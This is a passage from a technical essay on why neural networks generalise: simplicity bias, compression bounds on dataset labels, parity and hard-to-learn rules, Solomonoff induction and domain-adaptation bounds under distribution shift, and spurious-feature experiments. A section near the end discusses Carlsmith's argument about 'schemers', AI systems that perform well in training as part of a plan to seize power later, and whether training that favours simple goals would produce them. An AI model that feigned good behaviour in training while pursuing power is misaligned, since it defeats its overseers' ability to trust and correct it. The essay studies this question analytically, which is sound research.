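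Furman's clearest example is a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours. It trained on only some of the possible pairs and soon memorized them, but did no better than chance on the rest. After much more training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers who examined the weights found that the network had placed the numbers around a circle and was adding them by adding angles. A penalty on large weights drove the change, so the example doesn't show that networks find short procedures without one. He also accepts that researchers have rarely found such a clear program inside a network.

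In the comments, Artemy Kolchinsky objected that a network is already a program, and that its length doesn't depend on its weights. He suggested talking about simple functions instead. Furman replied that two settings of the weights can compute the same function and still respond differently to further training, so the program matters as well as the function. But he agreed that explaining success on real tasks requires both that the learner favours simplicity and that real tasks tend to have simple solutions. He added that the second condition still needs an explanation, because it is a fact about the world and not about networks.

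### Using networks to measure tasks

Physics gives some reasons to expect real tasks to be simple, and researchers can also examine the tasks directly. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) uses trained networks to put an upper limit on the complexity of a dataset's labels.

Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have a set of photographs, and the sender wants to transmit the labels. The sender first transmits a trained network, which gives each possible label for each photograph a probability. A standard code can then transmit a label to which the network gives probability p in about −log₂ p bits. If Y is the list of labels and X the list of photographs, this gives

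K(Y|X) ≤ (total log loss in bits) + K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + c,

where K(p) is the length of the shortest description of the network and c is a small constant. Any compressed file of the network gives an upper limit on K(p).

Suppose a dataset has 50,000 photographs in ten equally common categories. Listing the labels directly takes about 166,000 bits. Now suppose a network compresses to 40,000 bits and has an average log loss of 1 bit per photograph, so encoding the labels using its predictions takes 50,000 bits. The software for unpacking the network adds about 20,000 bits, roughly the size of the software that Goldblum and colleagues used. The total is 110,000 bits, about a third less than the direct list.

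They applied the method to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and various tables from a public archive. For the tables, they first made the categories equally common so that a network couldn't save bits by always predicting the most common one. The networks compressed the labels for both image datasets and most of the tables to well below the length of the direct list.

This is overwhelming evidence that the labels aren't random, because random labels almost never compress. But even a small saving, such as from 166,000 bits to 165,000, is enough to show that, and the network has still found no pattern in most of what those labels contain. The size of the saving therefore matters more for prediction than the tiny probability that it arose by chance. The method also can't show that a task is complex, because there may be a shorter description that no network has found.

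Goldblum and colleagues also compressed some datasets without their labels. A collection of Amazon reviews shrank to 393 megabytes, but only to 837 megabytes after they shuffled it. Recorded speech shrank to 8.36 gigabytes, and to 9.69 gigabytes after shuffling. These results show that the inputs have plenty of structure, but not that the relation between inputs and labels is simple, which is what a classifier needs.

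### Image networks on tables

A bias might suit photographs only because engineers designed it for photographs. To test this, Goldblum and colleagues gave image networks data from tables on subjects such as advertisement clicks and airline delays. They turned the columns into pixels of a grey image and filled any remaining space with zeros. Which pixels were neighbours had no meaning in these images, so a convolutional network lost its usual advantage.

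The networks still predicted well. Goldblum and colleagues then compressed them and used Lotfi and colleagues' method to calculate bounds on the networks' error from the file sizes. The bounds were close to the measured errors, so Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a preference for simple functions explains almost all of the networks' success on these tables.

The bounds show that networks with short descriptions were enough for these tasks and that training found them. Nobody had designed the networks for tables, so this is good evidence that the match extends beyond images. It doesn't show that the networks' bias was the best one for tables, and other experiments suggest that it often isn't.

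### Language models and simple sequences

Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether language models assign higher probability to simpler number sequences. They generated sequences from short formulas built from addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position i in the sequence. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. The probability that GPT-3 models assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity increased. The largest model assigned more probability to simple sequences than a much smaller one did.

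GPT-3 could have learned this preference from the human-written text it was trained on, so Goldblum and colleagues tested untrained GPT-2 models with random weights. They generated a million sequences of ten binary symbols with these models and measured each sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, so 0101010101 has a complexity of 2. Simpler sequences were again exponentially more likely. The untrained models could also continue simple sequences with better-than-chance accuracy, although their average accuracy over all 1,024 possible sequences has to be 50%.

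For sequences of 100 symbols, they compared average complexities:

| Source | Untrained | Trained on text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

Coin tosses averaged 98.36. With 100,000 samples from each source, the untrained models' difference of about 0.36 can't be due to chance, but it is tiny. The models could still strongly prefer the simplest sequences. If one sample in 270 were all 0s or all 1s and the rest were coin tosses, the average would fall by the same amount, even though coin tosses produce such a sequence only once in 2^99 attempts. The much larger drop after training comes from the text as well as the design, so it reflects how repetitive text is more than any bias the models began with.

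### Short rules that networks miss

Parity is a well-known example of a short rule that networks do not learn easily, so they do not simply favour functions with low Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no inputs, and the label depends on whether an odd number of the inputs in a secret set of 50 are on. There are about 10^29 possible secret sets, so 97 bits are enough to specify one. By the bound for zero training error, a learner that tries every set and picks one that fits about 280 examples has at least a 95% chance of getting an error below 25%. An error that low means it has found the exact rule, because any two different parity rules disagree on half of all possible examples.

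That last fact also makes parity hard to learn by small adjustments. A learner that has found 49 of the 50 secret inputs and nothing else still gets half the answers wrong, so it has no sign that it is close. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, prove a limit for one kind of gradient training, which changes one weight at a time and rounds the gradient from each example to b bits. If there are N possible rules, reaching an error of 25% takes a number of fresh examples that grows at least as fast as

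√N / 2^b.

With 10^29 rules and 16 bits, that is about 5 billion, ignoring a constant factor.

The theorem doesn't cover all training. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that stochastic gradient descent can in principle go beyond such limits, and that the paper's negative results need extra restrictions, such as on how many weights change at each step. Some fast methods can also learn parity. Someone who knows that the rule is a parity can find the secret set from little more than 100 examples by solving a system of linear equations.

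Networks can learn a parity that involves only a few inputs. A commenter on Furman's post noted that learning a parity of k inputs out of n takes close to n^k steps, which is about a million for 3 inputs out of 100. The commenter also recalled an experiment in which the label was the parity of several simple judgments about images. Training stopped working at around four judgments, but it worked with up to 20 when the network was also given the answers to the separate judgments. So the network could represent the rule even when training without those answers failed to find it.

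Singhal and colleagues trained transformers on several tasks with short rules, such as computing parities and recognising palindromes and prime numbers. The transformers often fitted the training data but failed to generalize reliably. The researchers then used a language model to propose short programs, ran each one and kept the program with the fewest errors on held-out examples. This often recovered the exact rule from 200 examples. For prime numbers, the language model's first programs were guesses based on digits, but it eventually produced a standard test for primes, which labelled everything correctly.

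The language model is also a neural network, but it has learned from people's writing which programs are worth trying. So a network can give a useful rule a reasonable probability when it writes programs, even if it would almost never find the same rule when learning to output labels directly.

Pseudorandom functions are even harder to learn. They have short programs that include a secret key, but their outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. Furman points out that if training could learn such functions in a reasonable time, it could also be used to distinguish their outputs from real coin tosses, which would break the cryptography that relies on them. A Bayesian learner with unlimited computing power could learn them, because some setting of a large enough network's weights computes the function with the right key, and a few hundred examples would rule out nearly all the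 alternatives.

These cases limit how far the comparison between training and random sampling applies, although it held up well on small image tasks. Furman thinks there is a good chance that the Bayesian account gives about 80% of the explanation, with the rest depending on how training proceeds. The cases also change what "simple" has to mean in the empirical account. A function must have a short description and also be reachable through small improvements. The account can still be right about photographs, but a short program for a task doesn't guarantee that a network will learn it.

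### Tasks that need a different bias

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for more ordinary tasks than parity and cryptography where the usual bias is a handicap. They changed the bias by replacing the ReLU rule with other activation functions.

Their method had two loops. The inner loop trained a network with one activation function, starting from new random weights each time. The outer loop adjusted about 50 points on the activation function's curve to improve accuracy on held-out data, so the curve could be smooth, wavy or jagged. The researchers measured a trained network's complexity by how much its output rose and fell along straight lines between training examples.

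For image classification, the search found almost nothing better than ReLU. When it started from ReLU, it ended with a slightly smoother curve close to GeLU, which engineers already use widely. However, *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) warns against treating all image tasks alike and examines how the role of the bias differs among them.

The result changed when Teney and colleagues kept the same images but had the network output a number instead of a category. For a picture of a 7, it had to output a quantity close to 7. New activation functions gave clearly better accuracy on this task, and the better networks computed more complex functions. The images and correct answers were the same, so the format of the answer alone changed which bias worked best.

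On 16 real tables of data, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds. A small change in one column, such as the day of the week, may change the answer abruptly, and a bias towards smooth functions makes that hard to learn. Networks with learned activation functions did as well as the trees. But the best level of complexity varied between tables, and ReLU already worked well on some.

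The largest differences were on 22 arithmetic tasks. Networks using one activation function learned from all of these tasks together averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for networks using ReLU. On clock addition, networks with a learned activation function reached high accuracy about ten times faster. The learned function looked like a sine wave, which makes sense if the solution involves moving around a circle.

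The search selected for accuracy, so some improvement was expected, but the same kind of search improved image classification very little. The networks were also small, with at most four hidden layers, so larger designs may already reduce the problem. Clock addition has a very short rule, but its output goes up and down many times, so it counts as complex on the measure used here. ReLU networks had trouble with it because they favour smooth functions. A learner that favoured short programs might have done much better, so the arithmetic results aren't evidence against a bias towards short descriptions.

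Teney and colleagues accept that the usual bias works very well on average. Goldblum and colleagues go further and, like Wilson, recommend a single flexible learner that prefers simple solutions. In one test they combined a small image network with a large one and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The combination scored 93.9% on CIFAR-10, where the large network alone got 72.0%, and 81.1% on the much bigger ImageNet, where the small one got 69.8%. But on CIFAR-100 it scored 72.0%, below the small network's 75.2%. The test shows that one learner can adapt to different amounts of data, but not that one kind of simplicity suits both photographs and clock arithmetic.

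### Simple according to which code?

Sterkenburg objects to the way some researchers connect these findings with Solomonoff induction. Any prior corresponds to a code in which a function with probability P takes about −log₂ P bits, so every learner that a computer can run is biased towards functions that are simple in some code. The altered network from the criticism of singular learning theory favours a random table and its reverse, and even these count as "simple" in a code that gives them short codewords.

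Mingard and colleagues treat their measure based on file compression as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and see a resemblance between the networks' prior and Solomonoff's. Sterkenburg replies that there is no single universal prior for the networks' prior to resemble. He thinks it would be more useful to ask which assumptions the networks' prior encodes and what kind of data they suit. Kolchinsky supports this in his last comment in the exchange with Furman, where he argues that if simplicity in general were enough, network design and training on altered copies of images wouldn't matter much, but they do.

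The best reply is to drop the link to Solomonoff and rely on the measurements. Engineers developed this kind of compression in the 1970s to shorten files, not to explain neural networks. Random networks could have favoured functions that it compresses badly, as the altered network would. The researchers also got similar results with other measures, including the length of Boolean formulas. Some code can always be found in which a network's bias counts as a bias towards simplicity, but this result is a discovery because the code was chosen beforehand. Sterkenburg himself calls the match between such a prior and real data "interesting and possibly significant".

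I think this reply works and makes the empirical account stronger than the argument from a universal prior, because the account has to specify how it measures simplicity and can then be tested and found wrong. For example, it would fail on parity if it measured simplicity by program length.

### Who chooses the tasks

People may also have created part of the match. Researchers try many network designs and keep those that do well on popular datasets. Teney and colleagues say this is why ReLU suits image classification, since the field settled on its designs largely by improving performance on vision tasks. Such a search can be effective. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that someone could use 20,000 held-out examples to choose the best of 100 million models, and be 99% confident that its measured error is within 3.4 percentage points of its true error.

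People also change tasks to suit the networks. Networks have difficulty predicting quantities, so engineers often divide the range into intervals and train the network to predict the interval instead. They usually choose a table's columns because they expect them to be relevant. They also tend to drop projects in which nothing works, so the tasks in public archives are probably more learnable than tasks in general.

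Selecting among random tasks would almost never yield a simple one. If people searched a trillion random labelings, the chance of finding any with a description at least 100 bits shorter than a direct list of its labels would be less than one in 10^17. So the world must contain many tasks with real structure for people to choose from. But selection can make such tasks look much more typical than they are, and there is no obvious way to draw a fair sample of all the prediction problems people might have posed. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that their observations may not hold for all datasets.

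This matters most for someone facing a new task. People didn't choose photographs and tables at random, so networks' success on them mainly supports using networks on tasks that resemble the ones people kept. It is weaker evidence about a lake nobody has studied than success on randomly chosen tasks would be. Similarly, forecasters use the degree-day rule on lakes where it has worked, and those lakes may not be typical.

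## What each account predicts when the data change

A forecaster who learned a rule for lake ice in cold decades will have to use it in warmer ones. How much to trust the rule then depends on which account of simplicity is right. The 7-input example shows how the accounts differ. Suppose the first input is off in every training case and on in every later case. The rules "copy the third input" and "exactly one of the first and third inputs is on" agree on all 64 possible training inputs and disagree on all 64 possible later ones. Since no amount of training data can distinguish the two rules, a learner's choice between them depends entirely on its inductive bias.

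### Solomonoff induction and the cost of a switch

Solomonoff induction treats training data and later data as one long sequence, and a change partway through is another pattern that a program might produce. Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) states the method's guarantees without assuming that observations are independent or that the source behaves the same way over time.

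Some sequences follow one rule up to some step and a different rule afterwards. A program for such a sequence contains both rules, an instruction to switch, and the number of the step. If the step can be anywhere in the first million, its number takes about 20 bits, because 2^20 is just over a million. If the instruction and the new rule take another 10 bits, a program that switches at step 700,000 starts with 2^−30 of the weight of the program that never switches. All million switching programs together have about a thousandth of the weight of the program that never switches, so at every step before the switch the learner confidently expects the old rule to continue.

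When the switch comes, the learner is badly wrong and can lose up to 30 bits on that prediction. The program that never switches no longer fits the data, but the right switching program does, so the log-loss bound on the learner's total loss is only 30 bits higher than it would have been without a switch.

A loss of 30 bits is almost nothing when spread over a million predictions, but the bound also allows it to come all at once, as it tends to after a shift. Someone deciding whether to walk across a frozen lake needs the next prediction to be right, not just a low average loss over the century. Hutter acknowledges that total bounds "give no guarantee on the next instance". Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, explain that this limitation comes with universality. With n i.i.d. observations, a learner's estimates are typically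 accurate to within about 1/√n, but no useful statement of that kind holds for the Solomonoff mixture at a particular step.

Hutter does have a weak result about single steps. After n ones in a row, the mixture gives a 0 a probability of 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor. For most n this is below 1/n, but it rises when n has a short description, so the mixture gives a change a higher probability on day 2^20 than on a typical day around then. Hutter admits that this looks odd, but notes that people expected software to fail on 1 January 2000 for a similar reason.

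Chernov and colleagues also bound the errors still to come. After l observations x from a source μ, the expected total of future squared errors is at most about

[K(μ|x) + K(l)] ln 2,

where K(μ|x) is the length of the shortest description of the source for someone who already has the observations. If the data consist of one complicated colour picture repeated forever, the original bound allows for millions of errors, but after a single picture the new bound is a small constant. The same formula shows why past data don't help with a shift. If they contain no hint of the new rule or of when it will start, the bits that describe these things remain in the bound until the shift happens.

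Noisy rules take longer to replace. Suppose a lake froze in nine winters out of ten until the climate changed, and now freezes in one out of ten. Naming the year of the change within a 64-year record takes 6 bits. If the rest of the added description takes 10 bits, the rule that includes the change starts 16 bits behind the old rule. Each winter after the change narrows that gap by about 2.5 bits on average, so the learner needs six or seven winters to switch to the new rule.

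### Adding a term for the shift

The Occam bound and the original PAC-Bayes bounds limit the error on new cases from the training distribution. They remain true after a shift, but the forecaster now cares about different cases. In the 7-input example, both rules have zero error on the training distribution, so these bounds can't show that one of them will get every case wrong after the shift.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, add what is missing. They call the training distribution the *source* and the later one the *target*. For every rule in a class,

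target error ≤ source error + D + λ.

To find D, take each pair of rules in the class and compare how often they disagree on source cases with how often they disagree on target cases. D is the largest difference. (In the paper's notation it is half the "HΔH-divergence".) The last term, λ, is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single rule in the class achieves. The proof is short:

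1. Let h* be the rule that achieves this lowest total. Whenever another rule h is wrong, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on target cases.
2. Their rate of disagreement on target cases is at most D higher than on source cases.
3. When they disagree on a source case, one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.
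4. Adding these up gives the source error of h, D, and the two errors of h*, which make up λ.

Two threshold rules for a lake, set at 100 and 200 freezing degree days, disagree about every winter whose total falls between them. If 10% of past winters and 40% of future winters fall in that range, and no other pair of thresholds shows a bigger change, D is 0.30. Suppose the forecaster's rule was wrong in 5% of past winters, and the best threshold is wrong in 2% of winters in each period. The bound on the future error is then 5% + 30% + (2% + 2%), or 39%.

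A learner can estimate D without any target labels by training classifiers to tell source cases from target cases. The estimate is reliable if the class has finite VC dimension. Simplicity helps because a small class has fewer pairs of rules that could reveal a difference. In the 7-input example, the class of all functions has a D of 1, because some pairs agree on every source case and disagree on every target case. A much smaller class might contain only 14 rules: two that always give the same answer, yes or no, and twelve that copy or reverse one of the second to seventh inputs. If each combination of those six inputs is equally common before and after the shift, every pair of rules disagrees equally often in both periods, so D is zero.

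But a large λ can still make the guarantee useless. If the true rule is "copy the third input", λ is zero and the learner will make no errors. If it is "exactly one of the first and third inputs is on", the source and target errors of each of the 14 rules add up to 1, so λ is 1. The learner still fits the training data perfectly with "copy the third input", but then gets every later case wrong. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the general point that adaptation can fail even when the difference between the input distributions is zero. Estimating λ requires labels from the target.

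Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, derive a counterpart for a learner that draws hypotheses from a weighting Q. Draw two of them independently. For yes-or-no questions, the average error equals half the rate at which the two disagree, d, plus the rate at which both are wrong, e. Comparing source and target gives

average target error ≤ average source error + ½|d_target − d_source| + |e_target − e_source|.

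The disagreement term is an average over Q instead of a worst case over the class, so it is never larger than D. Computing the last term again requires target labels. Germain and colleagues write that in practice they assume it is low and ignore it.

They have a second bound that treats unfamiliar cases separately. In its simplest form it is

average target error ≤ ½ d_target + β e_source + η.

β is the largest factor by which any kind of case becomes more common after the shift, and η is at most the share of target cases of a kind that never occurs in the source. A kind of case includes the label, so a familiar input with a new answer counts as unfamiliar. If two hypotheses disagree on 10% of target cases and are both wrong on 2% of source cases, β is 3, and 20% of target cases are unfamiliar, the bound is 5% + 6% + 20%, or 31%. In the 7-input example, every target case is unfamiliar, so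 the bound is at its maximum and is useless. For a finite sample, both bounds also need the usual penalty for moving Q away from the prior.

Researchers are still trying to make such bounds more useful. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that earlier bounds become loose and impossible to estimate when the source and target distributions cover different inputs. They propose measures based on how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives extra weight to training cases that resemble later ones. The remaining gap consists of the ordinary generalization gap and an error from misjudging the weights.

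A learner can also refuse to predict when it can't certify that its rule will carry over, which would be sensible in the 7-input example. Even this can require a lot of resources. For rules that divide d-dimensional space with a flat boundary, *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that a broad family of algorithms needs resources that grow at least as fast as d raised to a multiple of 1/ε, where ε is the excess error allowed.

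Bayesian model comparison doesn't need a distance between distributions, but its prior has to give some probability to a change. Suppose one theory holds that a lake's behaviour will never change, and an equally probable theory holds that it will change in one of 100 winters, each equally likely. After 50 winters without a change, the second theory is still half as probable as the first. The chance of a change is 1 in 150 next winter, but 1 in 3 over the next 50 winters. A long record is therefore weaker evidence of permanence than it may seem, though the exact figures depend on the prior.

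### Assumptions weaker than i.i.d.

Some departures from the i.i.d. assumption are easy to accommodate, as Finzi and colleagues' bound for language models shows. If neighbouring winters resemble each other but winters more than five years apart are nearly independent, 50 winters provide roughly as much information as 10 independent ones. The guarantee is weaker but still holds, as long as the climate stays the same.

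The log-loss bound for mixtures needs no assumption about the data. It is a *regret* bound, which limits how much the learner's total loss can exceed that of the best rule on a list. With a list of 1,000 rules and a million steps, a learner can also compete with the best strategy that switches once from one rule to another. Naming the two rules and the step at which the switch happens takes 10 + 10 + 20 bits, so the extra loss is at most 40 bits. This is the earlier switching example with a short list of rules instead of all programs, so a computer can run it.

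*Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives a similar result for the universal mixture, which makes a finite number of errors whenever a predictor that knows the true source does. A predictor with low regret can still predict very badly if every rule on the list fails after a shift.

The LessWrong commenter wanted a justification for trusting a rule of thumb on its track record, and none of this provides one. *Exchangeability* is a candidate for a believable assumption that would. It requires only that every ordering of the cases be equally likely, so the cases don't have to be independent. If a rule is fixed in advance and exactly one of n + 1 cases is a failure, that failure is equally likely to be in any position. The probability that the rule works n times and then fails is therefore at most 1/(n + 1), or 1% for a rule with 99 successes.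 Like the Occam bound, this is the probability before seeing any of the cases, not the probability of failure after seeing 99 successes.

Exchangeability still fails when the next case differs from the earlier ones in a way that matters. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* recounts the old objection that Laplace's rule of succession gives a 10-year-old child an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old man an 81/82 chance. The man gets the higher chance because he has survived more years, but everyone knows that his next year is riskier than most of his earlier ones.

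We can also treat the rules themselves as the cases. Someone who has relied on 1,000 rules of thumb with good records, and has seen 20 of them fail within a year, has some evidence about the next such rule, even if they know nothing about how its own cases arise. I think this is closer to how people justify rules of thumb. It replaces the assumption that future winters resemble past ones with the assumption that this rule resembles other rules people have trusted, which is often easier to believe. It works badly when one cause, such as a warming climate, makes many rules fail together.

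### When the lasting rule is also the simplest

The empirical account makes a stronger prediction than the bounds do. If common neural networks favour simple functions, they should learn "copy the third input" in the 7-input example, and they should succeed after the shift if that rule still holds. They should fail if the simplest rule depends on a *spurious feature*, which predicts the label in the training data but not after the shift.

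Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, develop a theory of the favourable case. They start with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. They trained it on 200,000 small pictures of circles that varied in background colour, circle colour and size. Of the eight possible combinations, the training data contained one base combination and the three that differ from it in a single attribute. The model still produced good pictures of the other four when asked for them.

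To see why, they replaced the pictures with the corners of a cube and trained a small network to output whatever point it received. After training on points near four corners, the network also gave the right output near the other four. They then trained rival networks that behaved correctly near the first four corners but mapped points near the other four to random points or the wrong corners. The rivals consistently had a larger sum of squared weights and threshold terms. This is good evidence that arbitrary continuations are more complex for such a network, but it is less informative about a rival that is also simple, like the second rule in the 7-input example.

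The theory assumes *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. Many settings β of the parameters may fit the source equally well. Ge and colleagues assume that the true one, β*, has the lowest value of some measure R(β), such as the sum of squared weights. The learner then minimises

average training loss + λR(β),

where λ now stands for the strength of the penalty.

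In the *constant-gap* case, every other setting that fits the source has an R at least Δ higher than the true one. Ge and colleagues set

λ = (8B/Δ) √(ln n / n),

where n is the number of training cases and B√(ln n / n) limits the sampling error in the average loss. A wrong setting's extra penalty is then at least eight times that limit, so luck can't make it win. As n grows, λ shrinks to zero and the penalty distorts the answer less and less. With enough data, the learner's extra loss on the target falls roughly as 1/n. One part of this extra loss grows when the target depends heavily on parameters that the source data determine poorly. Another part is proportional to 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples it.

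The *vanishing-gap* case allows wrong settings to be almost as simple as the true one, provided that they are also almost identical to it:

distance from β* ≤ (difference in R)^τ.

The exponent τ must be at least 9. This is a strict condition because it requires a setting whose R is 0.5 higher to be within about 0.002 of the true setting. Under this condition, the extra loss falls roughly as n^−(1 − 2/(3τ)), or n^−0.93 when τ is 9.

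Suppose the output is ax + bz, and z is zero throughout the training data. The data determine a but contain no information about b, and the penalty sets b to zero, which is right if z has no effect. But if z is wind and all the records come from calm winters, the learner will conclude that wind doesn't matter even if it does. In the circle pictures, by contrast, each attribute had varied by itself, so the learner only had to assume that the attributes don't interact.

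The guarantees also assume an idealised learner that finds the best setting exactly, and they don't cover networks with more parameters than the data can determine. They don't yet cover cases where two different settings compute the same function and are equally simple, which is common in neural networks. Ge and colleagues expect a modest extension to handle these cases.

### The predictions compared

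Experiments can't refute the theorems, so the last column of the table lists results that would count against relying on each account in practice.

| Account | What it assumes about the shift | What guarantee survives | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff induction | A program on the list predicts the whole sequence well, including the shift | A limit on total extra loss, with no protection at the shift | Good approximations recover slowly from shifts that have short descriptions |
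| Frequentist guarantees | The class can barely tell source from target, and one rule in it suits both | Source error + D + λ | Errors often jump when D is small, so λ must often be large |
| PAC-Bayes | Hypotheses drawn from Q disagree, and fail together, about as often as before | Germain and colleagues' bounds | Errors often jump although disagreement barely changes |
| Bayesian model comparison | The prior gives reasonable weight to the change that occurs | Correct odds, given the prior | Changes happen far more often than reasonable priors allow |
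| Empirical account | The rule that survives is the simplest for the network among those that fit | Ge and colleagues' rates, under their conditions | Networks fail when the surviving rule is simplest on a measure chosen beforehand, or regularly succeed when it isn't |

The empirical account is the most open to refutation. When two rules fit the training data perfectly, only this account predicts which one a network will follow after the data change, and an experimenter can check that prediction directly.

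### The missing-data objection

The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski reject the idea that simplicity can settle such questions. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* treats these questions as *identification problems*, which don't shrink as the sample grows. If some outcomes are missing, collecting more data in the same way leaves the same kinds of outcomes missing. A researcher needs either a different kind of data or an assumption about the unobserved cases.

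Their starting point is a simple identity. If a share q of outcomes is missing and all outcomes lie between 0 and 1, then

overall average = (1 − q) × observed average + q × missing average.

With no information about the missing cases, their average could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall average could be anywhere in an interval of width q, the fraction of cases that are missing. In a US election poll from May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded. Based on the data alone, his support could have been anywhere between 0.7% and 99.4%.

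Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that people who don't respond resemble those who do, at least within groups of similar people. Dominitz and Manski don't find this assumption credible, though they observe that its simplicity gives it a surface appeal to anyone who believes in Occam's razor. They would rather assume a limit on how much respondents and nonrespondents differ, and report the resulting range. If support among nonrespondents is within 5 percentage points of support among respondents, for instance, the range is 49.5% to 59.3%. A stronger assumption would narrow the range, but fewer people would have reason to believe it.

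Dominitz and Manski also treat extrapolation to a new population as a missing-data problem. Climate scientists, for example, have only one climate history. Several models fit it reasonably well, and the simplest isn't necessarily the most credible. Germain and colleagues treat unfamiliar cases similarly. Their term for these cases allows for the worst result on every case of a kind that the source never contains.

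I think the objection is right about what the data can establish. In the 7-input example, preferring "copy the third input" means making an assumption about the unseen half of the table, and a perfect record on the half already seen doesn't support that rule over its rival. Ge and colleagues' theory has the same problem, because it assumes that the true setting is the simplest one that fits.

The assumption can still be reasonable despite this objection. Physics sometimes gives independent reasons to expect a simple relation to continue, and a good record of similar extrapolations would be evidence too. Dominitz and Manski accept that credible assumptions can narrow the range, but admit that nobody has a precise definition of "credible". Their advice is most useful without such background knowledge. A forecaster who knows nothing about how a lake behaves in warm winters should give a range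 that includes the predictions of several rules, even if one rule is shorter than the others.

### Simple goals and new situations

A disputed argument about AI systems depends on the same step from training to new cases. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term *schemer* for a system that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate such a plan. According to the argument, training that favours simple goals would therefore tend to produce schemers, because it can select the simplest of a huge number of schemers' goals, while the goal the developers want may be complicated.

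In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith considers what "simple" means. A network could be simple because a short program does the same thing, or because it uses few parameters. Some people also call a hypothesis simple just because it has a high prior probability, which makes it true by definition that simple hypotheses are probable.

Carlsmith then estimates how many parameters a schemer's simpler goal could save. Any capable system will need concepts such as honesty whether or not it values them, so the only saving comes from which concept the system points to as its goal. With 2^50 concepts to choose from, 50 bits are enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a network with a trillion parameters. A schemer might also need extra parameters for its plotting. He concludes that schemers probably can have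 simpler goals, but that the advantage may be very small.

Whether 50 bits is small depends on how training works. It is a negligible share of the network's capacity, but if training resembles Bayesian sampling and every extra bit halves the prior, 50 bits make a goal about 10^15 times less likely. Nobody has measured a large network's prior over goals, so we can't tell from either comparison whether 50 bits is small.

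Carlsmith also argues that if simplicity had such a strong influence, training should produce systems with the simplest possible long-term goal, even one unrelated to their training. His example is a system that learned to collect gold coins but wants to maximise hydrogen. He is sceptical of that prediction. He adds that a bias towards simplicity may help networks because patterns in the world tend to be simple, but that this reason doesn't carry over to goals, because there is no "true goal" for a system to discover.

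A schemer and an honest system can behave identically throughout training, like the two rules in the 7-input example. The frequentist bounds apply equally to both until the situation changes, and they give no estimate of λ for situations in which the system could seize power. To predict the system's behaviour there from simplicity, someone would have to choose a measure of simplicity in advance and show that it predicts how networks generalise to unfamiliar cases.

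## Experiments on simplicity bias under distribution shift

A network trained to distinguish swans from bears can do well by checking whether the animal is white, but this rule fails on polar bears. Colour is therefore a spurious feature, while shape still predicts the label. To find out which of two such features a network relies on, experimenters train it on data in which both predict the label. They then break the link between one feature and the label and measure the network's accuracy again.

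### One simple feature among many complex ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) decided in advance to measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to make the best use of it. If all the negative cases lie on the left and all the positive ones on the right, one piece is enough, and the feature is *linear*. In a *5-slab* feature, the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, so the boundary needs four pieces.

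In Shah and colleagues' first dataset, each case had one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, and any one of the 50 was enough for perfect accuracy. To see which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the cases, which removes its connection with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 others had no effect. Increasing the number of 5-slab features to 249 did not change these results. The network's confidence also stayed the same when the complex features contradicted the simple one, so monitoring confidence would not have revealed such a shift.

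The networks were able to learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy with the same number of training cases. In another dataset, which had a 5-slab feature and 7-slab features, the networks used only the 5-slab one. Whether a network learns a feature therefore depends on which other features are available.

The same thing happened with images. Each picture had either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to classify using only the cars and trucks.

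The bias can also reduce accuracy without any shift. In one test, the linear feature carried no information in 10% of cases, so a network using it alone could get at most 95% right, while a network using any one of the 7-slab features could get 100%. The networks used the linear feature anyway and scored about 95% on new cases. Adjusting four training settings didn't help. On the other datasets, neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately altered inputs made the networks use the complex features.

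### Training networks to differ

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) tried to get networks to learn the features they normally ignore. They trained many networks at once and added a penalty when two of them responded in the same way to small changes in the input. Every network still had to fit the training labels, so the penalty pushed them towards different features.

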